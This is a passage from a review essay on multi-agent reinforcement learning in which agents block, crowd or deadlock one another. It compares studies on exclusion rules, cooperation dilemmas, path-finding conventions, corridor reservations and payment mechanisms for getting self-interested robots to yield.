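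Under soft exclusion, removing the rule means removing a penalty, so the rewards change too. The test is still useful if nothing else changes. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can work out unstated social norms, removed two penalties together, one of 5 for a collision and one of 20 for breaking a norm. With both penalties, two deep Q-networks completed their task in only 10.7% and 16.0% of episodes on a familiar layout. Without either penalty, the networks completed it in 100% and 98.3%. *NormGym* reports only the combined effect, so its results don't show how much of the difference was due to the collision penalty.

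Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026), in *IMAGINE*, had a similar problem with simulated drones trained to explore a building. Early versions with a collision penalty stayed still to avoid crashing. The drones started moving when they were rewarded only for newly discovered area, instead of the total discovered so far. The old reward may have contributed to the problem, since a drone that stood still kept receiving reward for area it had already discovered.

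When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in some of their commons runs, they removed a weapon but did not change whether agents could overlap, so those runs do not test the exclusion rule either.

### Searching for a hidden patch

Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-Spatial Dependencies for Learning Visual Navigation*, came closer to a clean test. They trained one agent at a time to find a hidden patch in a square arena. The patch was always in the same place and the agent could tell the four walls apart, so it could learn to find the patch on its own. It could also watch up to five other agents, which followed fixed rules. "Direct" agents walked straight to the patch, and "random" agents wandered. The learner saw along eight lines of sight, each ending at the first wall or agent. It could also see whether another agent was already on the patch.

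In the main experiment, agents have solid bodies. An agent that runs into another can still move in any direction that the other's body does not block. If a direct agent gets stuck, it heads in a random direction for five time steps.

Govoni and Romanczuk trained the learner with evolution strategies, not reinforcement learning. This method tries many variants of a neural network and shifts the network towards those that perform better over a whole run. They scored each agent by the time it took to reach the patch, plus the remaining distance if it ran out of time. They trained 40 agents for each combination of direct and random companions.

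They then tested each trained agent alone, and again with one other agent standing on the patch. The results fell into three groups:

- Navigators were about as fast alone as with the other agent there.
- Followers hardly moved unless they could see another agent.
- Hybrids typically used the walls to get near the patch and other agents to find the last part of the way.

Followers became more common as the number of direct agents rose from zero to two. With three to five, hybrids increasingly replaced followers, while navigators remained at about a third. Performance generally got worse with more direct agents, even though they are reliable guides. Navigators and hybrids spent more time close to the patch without reaching it, and their paths changed from straight lines to loops.

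Govoni and Romanczuk infer that direct agents arrive first and block the patch, and that looping, although slower, may be a more dependable way around them. Consistent with this, travel times increased sharply with 10 to 20 direct agents, while large numbers of random agents, which don't head for the patch, had less effect.

To test the role of blocking, they trained new agents in three modified versions:

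| Change | Blocking at the patch | Followers in groups with random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass through each other | None, and performance improved | Rarer |
| Agents stay solid, but the learner can sense its own collisions | Reduced, and performance improved | Rarer |
| Agents stay solid, but the others start near the learner | Little effect | Much more common |

The collision-free version shows that solid bodies slowed the learner down. Removing collisions also made followers rarer in groups that included random agents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if blocking discourages agents from following others to the patch. This may be because followers in such groups tend to wait until they see someone on the patch, since a random agent could lead them astray. When nobody can obstruct the patch, an agent that finds its own way arrives sooner, so waiting puts a follower at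 a greater disadvantage.

Followers also became rarer when agents stayed solid and the learner could sense collisions, so the decline did not require removing the exclusion rule. Being able to see other agents seems to matter more. When the others started about a fifth as far away, the learner was roughly four times as likely to see them, and following became much more common.

The comparison is limited because removing collisions also affected the direct agents. They no longer got stuck on each other, so they probably reached the patch sooner and gave the learner better information. Testing the looping agents without collisions would show how much of their delay came from the loops themselves. Only one agent learned, so the experiment shows how an agent copes with others in its way, but not whether two learners would learn to yield or take turns.

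### Food that only one agent can take

An exclusion rule can also apply to a resource instead of a body. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) compares two such rules using independent reinforcement learners. Groups of 25 or 50 agents search a square area for hidden targets, each worth a reward of 1. Agents cannot see targets, but they can see other agents within a narrow cone and whether any of them has just found a target. Agents do not block one another's paths and affect one another's movements only through what they see.

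After an agent collects a target, the target becomes unavailable for a while. In the "competitive" version, the target is unavailable to every agent, and in the "cooperative" version, only to the agent that collected it. Both versions use the same rewards and learning method.

Agents that could see only a short distance searched much as they would alone, but those that could see far enough learned to wander until they saw a successful agent and then head straight for it. This made them gather in clusters, although they earned nothing for being near each other. In one cooperative setting, agents adopted this strategy once they could see six steps ahead. Under the competitive rule, they never adopted it in that setting, and in settings where they did, they had to see further than under the cooperative rule.

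Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain that when a nearby agent has just found a target, the target is empty for all other agents. If that agent is farther away, the target may have recovered by the time a follower arrives.

The competitive rule also reduces the total supply of food, but this probably does not explain the delay. In the cooperative version, agents began to gather at shorter visual ranges when there were fewer targets, so scarcity alone should make the change happen at a shorter range.

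### Solid players in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon (2014) varied the size of agents' bodies in *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents*, though their agents did not learn by reinforcement. In most runs, 1,024 players moved at random on a continuous surface and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone within a fixed distance. A move failed if it would make two bodies overlap. Two cooperators scored 1 each, a defector scored 1.1 against a cooperator, and all other scores were 0. After each round, a player picked a random neighbour and sometimes copied its strategy if that neighbour had scored higher.

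Players with no size always ended up all cooperating or all defecting. *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* (2009) had already found that one strategy takes over when such players move, and that cooperation never survives if they move too fast. With solid bodies, cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely. In one set of runs, players interacted with others up to 1.87 times the typical spacing away. Cooperators took over when bodies covered less than about 37% of the surface, or were less than about 0.69 spacings wide. Just above that coverage, some defectors survived and about 85% of players cooperated.

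Vainstein and colleagues think both strategies survive among solid players because, when crowded, they can hardly move and keep meeting the same neighbours. They argue that this benefits cooperation, but in these runs there were fewer cooperators when bodies were solid than when they could overlap. One could test whether restricted movement is enough for both strategies to survive by using players without size and confining each to a small area. If both still survived, their survival would not depend on bodies taking up space.

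This comparison isolates the effect of exclusion fairly well because body size and interaction distance are separate settings. On a grid, players usually interact with their four nearest neighbours, so the exclusion rule also limits how many partners each player has. Letting several players share a cell would also change the game by giving each player more opponents.

### Learning players on a grid with empty cells

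*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) places players on a 100 × 100 grid. Each cell is empty or holds one player, and players can move only to empty neighbouring cells. Every player is an independent Q-learner whose state is only its own last action, cooperate or defect. In most of the tests, a defector earned 1.4 from each cooperating neighbour, two cooperators earned 1 each, and all other payoffs were 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting against a cooperator (greed), but there is strictly no fear, because a player facing a defector earns 0 whether it defects (P) or cooperates (S).

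Players that could only choose whether to cooperate or defect cooperated more when the grid had more empty cells, but this is not good evidence that they learned to cooperate. At a density of 0.1, about 66% of players have no neighbours, compared with about 6% at a density of 0.5. Players without neighbours earn nothing whatever they do, so they choose at random and cooperate about half the time.

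Letting these players move made little difference, although cooperation was lowest when attempts to move rarely succeeded. Mangold and colleagues then replaced the choice between cooperating and defecting with the option to copy the most successful neighbour. Cooperation disappeared at almost every density and speed, except when movement was slow and the density was near 0.59, where occupied cells first form a cluster that spans the grid. Players that copied formed cooperative clusters, while most of those that moved were defectors. When movement was fast, defectors reached the clusters and earned more than the cooperators they exploited, who then copied them.

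The benefit of limited movement does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) reports that even random movement can greatly increase cooperation when players follow a fixed rule of copying their most successful neighbour.

Mangold and colleagues next added an option to "persist", which means keeping both one's strategy and one's place. Cooperation rose and appeared at some lower densities where it had previously died out. The cooperative clusters contained both players that copied and players that persisted. Mangold and colleagues call these clusters mutualistic because each group seems to help the other. Persistent players surround the copying players and keep them from imitating successful defectors. The persistent players earn more because their neighbours cooperate.

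The main evidence for this is that the two groups appear together in maps of the grid, and that players' choices of action correlate with whether they cooperate. A stronger test would be to force the persistent players at the edge of a cluster to copy instead, and check whether the cluster collapses.

The exclusion rule may also protect these clusters, since a persistent player keeps any moving defector out of its cell. If players could share cells, a defector could move into the middle of a cluster. Mangold and colleagues never allowed sharing, so their results do not distinguish this protection from the effect of having fewer defectors to imitate.

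### Cooperators that crowd onto the same patches

The agents in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* can share a patch, with the crowding penalty described earlier. The world is a ring of 64 patches with 448 cooperators and 192 defectors. Cooperators give up some of their own reward to produce a resource that everyone on their patch consumes. Agents never change type. They learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, using separate Q-tables.

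The researchers varied which agents learned, and moved the others at random. The clustering index in the table is about 1 when cooperators are spread at random and higher when they gather on fewer patches:

| Who learned to move | Clustering of cooperators | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 7.9 | 1,977 |

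When only defectors learned, they spread out more evenly than they would by chance, and the total payoff rose slightly. When only cooperators learned, they moved towards richer patches and made them richer still by producing there, which attracted more cooperators. Removing the preference for richer patches from a simplified version of their policies eliminated the clusters.

Neither cooperators nor defectors gained from the clustering. The average cooperator had more resource around it (0.85, up from 0.70), but crowding reduced its payoff from 3.38 to 3.23. The totals imply that the average defector's payoff fell from about 3.6 to 1.6. Moving cooperators around the ring hardly changes total resource consumption but greatly affects crowding. If all 640 agents packed evenly into half of the patches, the total payoff lost to crowding would double from 320 to 640.

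The result also depended on the agents' training partners. Defectors trained alongside cooperators reduced clustering when the researchers tested them with those cooperators. When the researchers paired them with cooperators trained among random defectors, clustering rose from 24.7 to 45.6 and the total payoff fell to 883. Longer training also changed the ranking in the table. By episodes 1,400 to 1,600, the total payoff was lower when both types learned (1,587) than when only cooperators did (1,731).

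When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters travelled round the ring in all ten runs of both settings tested. Most agents had learned to favour the same direction, although nothing in their environment distinguished left from right. When the researchers removed this preference from the agents' policies, the clusters travelled in only 2 of 100 test runs, compared with 99 before. A convention about direction can therefore arise even when agents can share places.

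The researchers also tested a stronger form of soft exclusion by adding the crowding toll during training, but left it out when they measured payoffs. When both types learned at the same rate, clustering fell from 7.9 to 1.06 and the total payoff rose from 1,977 to 2,203. When only cooperators learned, the total rose to 2,038, which recovered about 63% of the loss. Since the world and the learning method stayed the same, this comparison shows that a larger penalty for sharing a place can make agents spread out.

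Clusters helped their members on Mangold and colleagues' grid but reduced everyone's payoffs on the ring. This difference cannot be attributed to the exclusion rule, because the payoffs also differed, and players on the grid chose whether to cooperate while agents on the ring chose only where to go.

### The missing comparison

Govoni and Romanczuk show that solid bodies can slow down a learner, and Vainstein and colleagues show that solid bodies can change which strategies survive among players that imitate one another. Neither experiment has several reinforcement learners adapting to one another. The studies with many such learners changed access to food, changed the penalty for crowding, or kept the same exclusion rule throughout, and none of them trained the same group with and without hard exclusion.

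The public goods ring would need only a small change, a limit on the number of agents per patch. With 640 agents on 64 patches, a limit of ten would fill the ring and stop all movement, but a limit of 20 would leave room to move while preventing the largest clusters. Everything else, including the crowding cost, could stay the same. If payoffs recovered, a limit on numbers could replace the toll.

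The apple games would be better for studying conflict. Melting Pot avatars could overlap if each had its own layer, with the walls copied onto every layer. If agents still drove rivals out of single-entrance rooms, they would not need solid bodies to hold a territory. If they stopped, a further experiment could test whether defenders had been blocking the entrance with their bodies or had relied on the narrow entrance to slow intruders while the defenders aimed.

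## Ways to prevent blocking and deadlock

Real robots can't pass through each other, as simulated agents can be programmed to do, so designers have to keep them moving by other means, such as changing the rewards they learn from, the conventions they follow, or the way they decide who goes first. Most of the methods below come from research on fleets with a single owner, who can install the same software in every robot.

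### Penalties for getting in the way

The most direct remedy is to penalise an agent for blocking others. PRIMAL, a path-finding system from 2019, did this. Phan, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based curricula for multi-agent path finding via reinforcement learning*, list its rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +20 |
| Time step | −0.3 |
| Waiting | −0.5 |
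| Collision | −2 |
| Blocking another agent | −2 |

PRIMAL used a shortest-path search to check whether one agent was blocking another, and penalized the agent that was. Without this penalty, an agent whose goal is in the middle of a corridor could rest there without losing any reward, so it would have no reason to move when another agent needs to pass. With the penalty, it loses 2 by staying put but only 0.9 by taking three steps out of the way.

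Penalties can also make agents too cautious. Phan and colleagues trained agents under hard exclusion, with a loss of 1 for every step before they reached their goals. The agents did worse when the researchers added a penalty of 0.5 to 4 for each collision. The researchers attribute this to the agents putting collision avoidance ahead of reaching their goals. Even without the penalty, the agents had some reason to avoid collisions, because a failed move wasted a step.

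Marcel Müller's dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes the same problem in a simulated factory with single-lane tracks. A vehicle lost 1 point for a collision and 0.01 points per second for each idle workstation, so a vehicle that never moved would lose 20 points over 1,000 seconds with two workstations. In a search for good training settings with two vehicles, many of the policies stood still and scored about −20. The best setting scored −16.9, only slightly better than standing still, and the worst scored −26.7.

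### Rewards that count other robots' lost time

Instead of penalising every collision equally, a designer can charge each robot for the time it costs the others. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, tested this with simulated robots that search an arena for pucks and carry them to a base. When a robot detects another within four centimetres, it stops foraging and chooses a direction to move. It then measures C, the time it takes to get clear, and P, the time it spends foraging before its next encounter. A self-interested reward is

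Ω = P − C

The reward aligned with the swarm's output is

Δ = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄

Here β is the value of a second of foraging, α is the cost of a second spent on a collision, n is the number of robots, and C̄ is the average time each other robot loses. A robot that loses a second incurs α and also misses the β it would have gained. Researchers call Δ a difference reward because it measures how one robot's behaviour changes the total. A robot cannot observe how much time the others lose, so it has to estimate C̄.

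For example, suppose two robots have α = β = 1. If one pushes ahead, it gets clear in 5 seconds and forages for 55, but the other loses 15 seconds. If it backs off, it takes 10 seconds to get clear and forages for 50, and the other loses only 5.

| Choice | Self-interested reward Ω | Aligned reward Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 55 − 5 = 50 | 50 − 2 × 15 = 20 |
| Back off | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 2 × 5 = 30 |

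Shtossel and Kaminka simulated 4 to 36 robots, which learned for 12 simulated hours before a 20-minute test. They compared two learning methods. The first kept a separate estimate for each of the 256 combinations of readings from eight sensors. The second, which they call modular, gave each sensor its own small learner and needed only 16 states in all, which suits robots with a few kilobytes of memory.

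With up to 12 robots and a central base, robots that learned collected about as many pucks as robots that chose directions at random. With about 28 or more robots, the 256-state learner did best. With the base in a corner, where robots collided more often, this learner did worse than random choice in sparse swarms and better only in very crowded ones. The modular learner did about as well as a standard fixed rule that steers towards the free space closest to the robot's current heading, except in an arena with two bases, where the learner did worse.

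Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the aligned reward with the self-interested one. The 256-state learner collected far fewer pucks, which is good evidence that the aligned reward had helped it. The modular learner did as well as before, and Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this.

Each sensor on a modular robot votes for a direction, and the robot picks a direction at random in proportion to the votes. A sensor that detects nothing always votes for its own direction, so only sensors that detect a neighbour use what they have learned. If only one sensor detects a neighbour, seven of the eight votes are fixed in advance, and learning determines only about one move in eight. Changing the reward could therefore have little effect. To check this, one could replace the learned votes with random ones and see whether the robots collect fewer pucks.

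### Corridor rules in PRIMAL2

A designer can also teach agents a convention directly. Damani, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *PRIMAL2*, extended PRIMAL to mazes and warehouses in which agents receive a new goal as soon as they reach the last one. Without any training in coordination, their agents learned to take the shortest path and ignore everyone else, even though coordinating could have earned them more. The researchers therefore taught them two conventions:

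- An agent should not enter a corridor if another agent inside is moving towards it.
- An agent should not turn back inside a corridor unless there is a deadlock.

The second convention makes the first easier to follow. Because agents inside a corridor do not turn back, an agent outside can tell which end they will come out of. Each agent's observation includes a map that marks a corridor entrance when an agent inside is heading for it.

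Damani and colleagues taught these conventions by having the simulator prevent agents from breaking them during training, while a separate training signal lowered the probability that the neural network gave to forbidden moves. They did not use rewards for this because they found that agents trained on rewards remained selfish. By the end of training, more than 99.5% of the agents' choices were valid. In about half of the training episodes, the agents also learned by imitating a central planner.

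The conventions made almost no difference with up to 64 agents. With 128 or more, they raised throughput, the number of goals reached per step, by about 10%. Damani and colleagues think the restrictions hurt small teams as much as they help them. This seems plausible, since an agent in a nearly empty maze seldom meets another in a corridor.

On warehouse maps with 1,024 to 2,048 agents, PRIMAL2 averaged 3.36 goals per step, compared with 2.10 for PRIMAL. A planner that computed paths for the whole fleet did better than PRIMAL2 with 128 to 512 agents (1.95 goals per step against 1.49), but ran out of time with larger fleets.

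The two conventions do not cover every case. If two agents reach opposite ends of an empty corridor at the same time, each finds it clear, and both may enter. A steady stream of agents in one direction can also keep those at the other end waiting indefinitely, because the corridor always contains an agent moving towards them.

### When learning beats fixed rules

Agents can also learn to handle deadlocks without being taught any conventions. Müller trained four robots in small grids modelled on warehouses and a factory. Each robot saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It earned 0.5 for first reaching its goal and another 1 if all four were on their goals at once, and lost 1 for each collision. The robots shared one policy during training but acted separately.

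Müller compared two learning methods, PPO and IMPALA, with two classical ones. In the first classical method, each robot searches for its own shortest path and reacts to the others as it goes. The second, conflict-based search, computes collision-free paths for the whole team before anyone moves. Each method had one minute to solve each of 100 random cases per layout:

| Layout | Separate shortest paths | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
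|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with open aisles | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Warehouse with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Warehouse with slanted "fishbone" aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Factory | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Simple rules were enough where robots had room to get round each other, and they needed no training. Learning helped most in the layout with dead ends, where a robot may have to back out to let another pass. Müller concludes that a planner can sometimes ignore deadlocks if a system runs well below capacity, but learning is worthwhile in congested layouts.

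The size of PPO's advantage depends on which planner it is compared with. PPO solved all the cases with dead ends, so conflict-based search must have failed there because it ran out of time, and a faster planner might have succeeded. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, the planner MAPF-LNS solved every test within its one-minute limit, including cases with hundreds of agents in which all the learned policies did badly. The maps were different, but the results show that learned policies do not beat planners in general. When conflict-based search succeeded, it also found shorter solutions than PPO, with a median of 28 steps against 38 in the layout with dead ends, though it may have solved mainly the easier cases.

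The learned policies also worked in teams somewhat larger than those they had trained in. On the open warehouse layout, PPO did well with up to eight robots and failed completely beyond 17, while conflict-based search failed completely beyond 13.

The policies transferred less well to new layouts. PPO trained only on the factory averaged 34.3% across all four layouts. Adding small deadlock exercises to its training lowered the average to 9.7%, while adding the fishbone warehouse raised it to 57.9%. Müller attributes the improvement to more varied training, but the fishbone warehouse was also one of the four test layouts, so at least part of the improvement probably came from training on it. Each policy also came from a single training run.

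### Corridor reservations

Agents do not need to learn who should yield if a shared system decides for them. Arul and Manocha (2022), in *Dense Multi-Agent Navigation Using Voronoi Cells and Congestion Metric-based Replanning*, use a database that lists every narrow passage and whether anyone has reserved it, in which direction and for how long. Their robots plan their routes and do not learn. A robot that comes within a set distance of a passage checks the database:

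- If the passage is free, the robot reserves it for the time it expects to be inside.
- If another robot has reserved it in the same direction, the robot may enter and extend the reservation.
- If another robot has reserved it in the opposite direction, the robot treats the entrance as blocked and plans another route.

If a robot is 5 seconds from a passage that takes 20 seconds to cross, it reserves the passage from second 5 to second 25. A robot following 4 seconds behind extends the reservation to second 29. As with the PRIMAL2 conventions, enough robots in a row can keep the passage closed to robots coming the other way. Those robots need a second passage, because the three rules do not queue them for the first.

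No robot deadlocked in any of the tests. In the largest test, 4 of 60 robots collided, and the average path was 45.4 metres long. When the robots planned their paths without considering one another, the average was 37.4 metres, but all 60 collided.

This comparison does not show how much the reservations contributed, because Arul and Manocha's robots also avoided crowded routes and kept to a safe area around themselves, while the robots they were compared with did neither. Testing the full method without the database would separate these effects. The database also requires a reliable connection to a central server, and the method assumes that all robots navigate the same way.

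### One shared field for ten thousand agents

Instead of reserving whole corridors, a central system can allocate individual cells at every step. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, trained such a system for fleets in which every agent that reaches a goal receives another. The method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

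1. Before the fleet starts, the system computes distances to every goal. These give each agent a basic preference for moves that bring it closer, without regard to traffic.
2. At every step, one neural network reads the whole map, including where the agents are and where they are going. It gives each cell a score for waiting there and for moving in each of four directions. These scores are the shared field.
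3. For each agent, the system considers possible routes over the next four steps. It combines the agent's basic preferences with the scores along each route to get a probability for each next move.
4. An allocation procedure then lowers the probability of moving into cells that too many agents want.
5. Each agent makes its most probable move. If two agents still choose the same cell or try to swap places, the simulator cancels the moves that conflict.

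The fourth step penalises entering a cell that too many agents are likely to enter. Suppose agent A has a 90% probability of entering a cell and agent B has a 60% probability. The expected number of agents entering is 1.5, but the cell holds only one. In a simplified version of the procedure, the system raises the penalty, which reduces both agents' odds of entering by the same factor, until the expected number falls to 1. This leaves A with a probability of 71% and B with 29%, so A enters and B does something else. The procedure adjusts all the cells together, because an agent turned away from one cell may try to enter another. It also penalises moves into a cell whose occupant is likely to be coming the other way.

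The network learned from a single reward, the number of goals that the whole fleet reached per step. Choe trained one version on small warehouse-like maps and another on small random maps and city streets, with at most 140 agents. Choe then used them without retraining on six larger maps with 10,000 agents, which filled 17% to 26% of the free cells. The table compares them with whichever of nine other methods did best on each map:

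| Map | Shared field: goals per step | Best other method: goals per step | Shared field: time per step | Best other method: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.31 | 42.79 | 8.4 ms | 1,809 ms |
| Sorting centre | 44.20 | 44.25 | 7.7 ms | 1,315 ms |
| Berlin streets | 32.99 | 30.02 | 8.7 ms | 300 ms |
| Paris streets | 33.17 | 30.89 | 8.7 ms | 311 ms |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.19 | 54.80 | 5.8 ms | 1,869 ms |
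| Random, 20% obstacles | 47.52 | 45.90 | 7.2 ms | 1,883 ms |

The shared field came within about 1% of the best of the other methods or beat it, and was at least 34 times faster. A simple priority rule called PIBT was about as fast, but its agents reached only 19.07 goals per step in the warehouse and 15.39 in Paris. These times don't include preparing each map.

Choe also retrained the system without the allocation procedure. Throughput fell from 54.47 to 27.85 with 12,000 agents on the random map with 20% obstacles, but by only 2.4% on the map with 10% obstacles. Allocation matters most where agents have few ways around each other, which is also where Müller's robots gained most from learning.

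Agents that planned further ahead developed something like a convention for using passages. In a smaller warehouse with 400 agents, Choe compared systems that planned one step and four steps ahead. With one step, agents entered passages from both ends, and 12.3% of those leaving a passage came out the same end they had entered. With four steps, this fell to 7.1%, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. In one passage that Choe examined closely, almost all the traffic ran in one direction. Damani and colleagues had to teach their agents not to enter against the traffic, but Choe's agents developed a similar pattern when rewarded only for reaching goals.

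Throughput falls abruptly at very high densities. Choe suspects that when nearly every cell is in demand, a change in one place affects agents far away, and the allocation procedure stops before it has worked through the consequences. Giving the procedure more time recovered part of the lost throughput. The reward counts only the fleet's total, so the system may leave an agent in an awkward spot waiting for a long time. Choe leaves fairness between agents to future work.

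### Practising at short range first

Without a central system, agents have to learn both to find their goals and to deal with traffic. On large maps, an untrained agent may almost never reach its goal by chance, so it has little to learn from. Phan and colleagues' method, CACTUS, begins with goals one step away and moves them farther away as the agents improve.

After every 32 training episodes, the method computes the average share of agents that reached their goals and subtracts twice the standard deviation. If the result is at least 75%, the maximum distance grows by one step, so the task gets harder only when the agents succeed consistently. An average of 90% passes with a standard deviation of 5% (90 − 10 = 80) but fails with a standard deviation of 10% (90 − 20 = 70).

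C3LARA, a variant of CACTUS for crowded maps, places more goals where several agents' ranges overlap, so agents meet more often in training. Both were trained with eight agents. On maps with at most 10% obstacles, C3LARA got more than 80% of agents to their goals with up to 64 agents, while CACTUS got at least 60% there. A version of PRIMAL without imitation learning did worse than both. All the learned policies did badly with 256 or more agents, or with more than 20% obstacles.

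Mazes and rooms were much harder, and no method got more than a quarter of the agents to their goals there. In tests with two agents, the policies succeeded at least 65% of the time when the agents had to swap positions, pass through a bottleneck or use an alcove to let the other by. They succeeded less than half the time when one agent had to leave its goal or take a long detour. Phan and colleagues think this is because agents learn to stay near their goals once the goals are within reach.

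The agents saw only a small area around themselves and seldom learned from short-range practice when to move away from a goal. A conflict of interest probably isn't the cause, since the training method took account of the sum of all the agents' rewards and so could reward an agent for stepping aside for a partner.

### Settling priority by dialogue

Agents without shared training or a central system can still negotiate when they meet. Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra (2025), in *GAMECHAT*, gave each of two simulated robots a language model and a task unknown to the other, such as taking someone to hospital, the airport or a grocery shop. These robots need only a common language, whereas Hayler and colleagues' agents needed shared principles before they met.

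When the robots see each other, they discuss whose task is more urgent while they keep moving. If they agree, the robot with the more urgent task becomes the leader and drives at full speed. The other becomes the follower and slows just enough to reach the doorway as the leader clears it. If the leader is a distance d₁ from the doorway, the follower is d₂ away and each robot has length l, the follower's speed is

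full speed × d₂ / (l + d₁)

If both agents are 4 metres away and each is 1 metre long, the follower drives at 80% of full speed, and neither has to stop or swerve. If they still have not agreed on their roles when each has sent four messages or they are about to collide, they use a fallback rule to assign them.

At a simulated intersection, GameChat cut the time for both robots to reach their goals by more than 35% compared with a simple baseline and more than 20% compared with a recent method. The robot with the more urgent task always went first, up from half the time. The models could also make finer distinctions, such as ranking a fire engine on its way to a burning flat above an ambulance.

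Mahadevan and colleagues call agents that may break an agreement "jerk agents", and they address the problem by making the agreement self-enforcing. They assume that every agent prefers any delay to a collision, so if the leader is going to drive through at full speed, the follower can only lose by speeding up. They describe the strategy as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that no agent gains by abandoning it at any later point if the others keep to it.

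This argument depends on the leader not giving way, but every robot has safety controls that slow it down to prevent a collision. A follower that refused to slow might therefore force the leader to brake, much as an agent in the crossing experiment could take the better role if its partner always avoided collisions.

The equilibrium also doesn't give an agent a reason to tell the truth about how urgent its task is. Both robots would rather go first, and the one with the more urgent task gets to. An owner who wanted faster grocery trips could instruct the robot to say that its passenger needed surgery. If the other robot believed this, its best response would be to yield.

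### Would self-interested agents comply?

GameChat is the only one of these methods designed for agents with separate interests. The others assume that a single owner, or a group of owners with a common aim, controls every agent. If each robot had a different owner, some of those owners could gain by deviating:

| Method | What it needs from every owner | How an owner could gain by deviating |
|---|---|---|
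| Aligned rewards | Trains robots to count others' lost time | Train robots on their own foraging time |
| Corridor conventions | Teaches the same rules | Enter against the traffic and rely on others to back out |
| Reservations | Uses the database honestly | Reserve passages early or for longer than necessary |
| Shared field | Lets a central system choose every move | Ignore an instruction to wait |
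| Dialogue | Describes its robots' tasks truthfully | Exaggerate how urgent a task is |

Making agents pay for priority can discourage exaggeration. Mahadevan and colleagues note that earlier systems have used auctions to decide who crosses first, but they object that the bids are often arbitrary and that a central coordinator has to run the auction. Still, payments have an advantage over dialogue because the right payment rule makes honesty each agent's best strategy.

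Suppose waiting would cost robot A €5 and robot B €3. Each reports its cost, and the one with the higher figure goes first and pays the other's reported cost. If both reports are accurate, A goes first and pays €3 to avoid a loss of €5. If B reports €6 instead, it goes first but pays €5 to avoid a loss of €3, which leaves it €2 worse off than an accurate report would. A also gains nothing by exaggerating, because its payment depends only on B's figure.

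Economists call the general version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent pays an amount equal to the total reward that the others lose because of its presence. In the earlier doorway example, an agent gained 0.1 by staying for an extra step while five others lost a total of 0.5. Under this rule, it would have to pay 0.5 to stay, so it would leave. The payment has the same effect as the last term in the swarm robots' aligned reward, but it works on agents that maximize only their own reward.

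The mechanism is hard to apply to a large fleet. To calculate the payments, the system must find the best plan for all the agents, and then the best plan without each agent in turn. For 100 agents, that could mean solving 101 path-finding problems, each of them NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A faster, approximate planner may undo the incentive to be honest, because an agent could sometimes get a better route by misstating its costs. Payments also favour owners with more money, so a rich tourist could outbid an ambulance. They affect only what agents report, so someone still has to make sure that a robot that loses the auction waits.

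Another approach is to make agents prefer fair outcomes, for example by subtracting part of the difference between their rewards. This can go wrong when agents start from unequal positions. In an example from Demir and colleagues, one prisoner faces 0 to 3 years, while the other, who has a prior conviction, faces 5 to 8.

If both prisoners cooperate, their sentences differ by five years. If the prisoner with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, they get 5 and 3 years, a difference of only two. A preference for equal sentences would give this prisoner an extra reason to defect. Measuring each sentence against the range that prisoner could have received removes the problem, because mutual cooperation then counts as perfectly equal and exploiting the other prisoner counts as the most unequal outcome possible.

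Robots in a corridor can have the same problem. If one has to travel 50 cells and the other 10, a preference for equal travel times would favour the first robot every time they meet, even if the second had already waited many times. Comparing their delays would be fairer.

A company can train its own robots to prefer fairness, but if a competitor trains robots to minimize only their own travel time, the fair robots may do most of the waiting.
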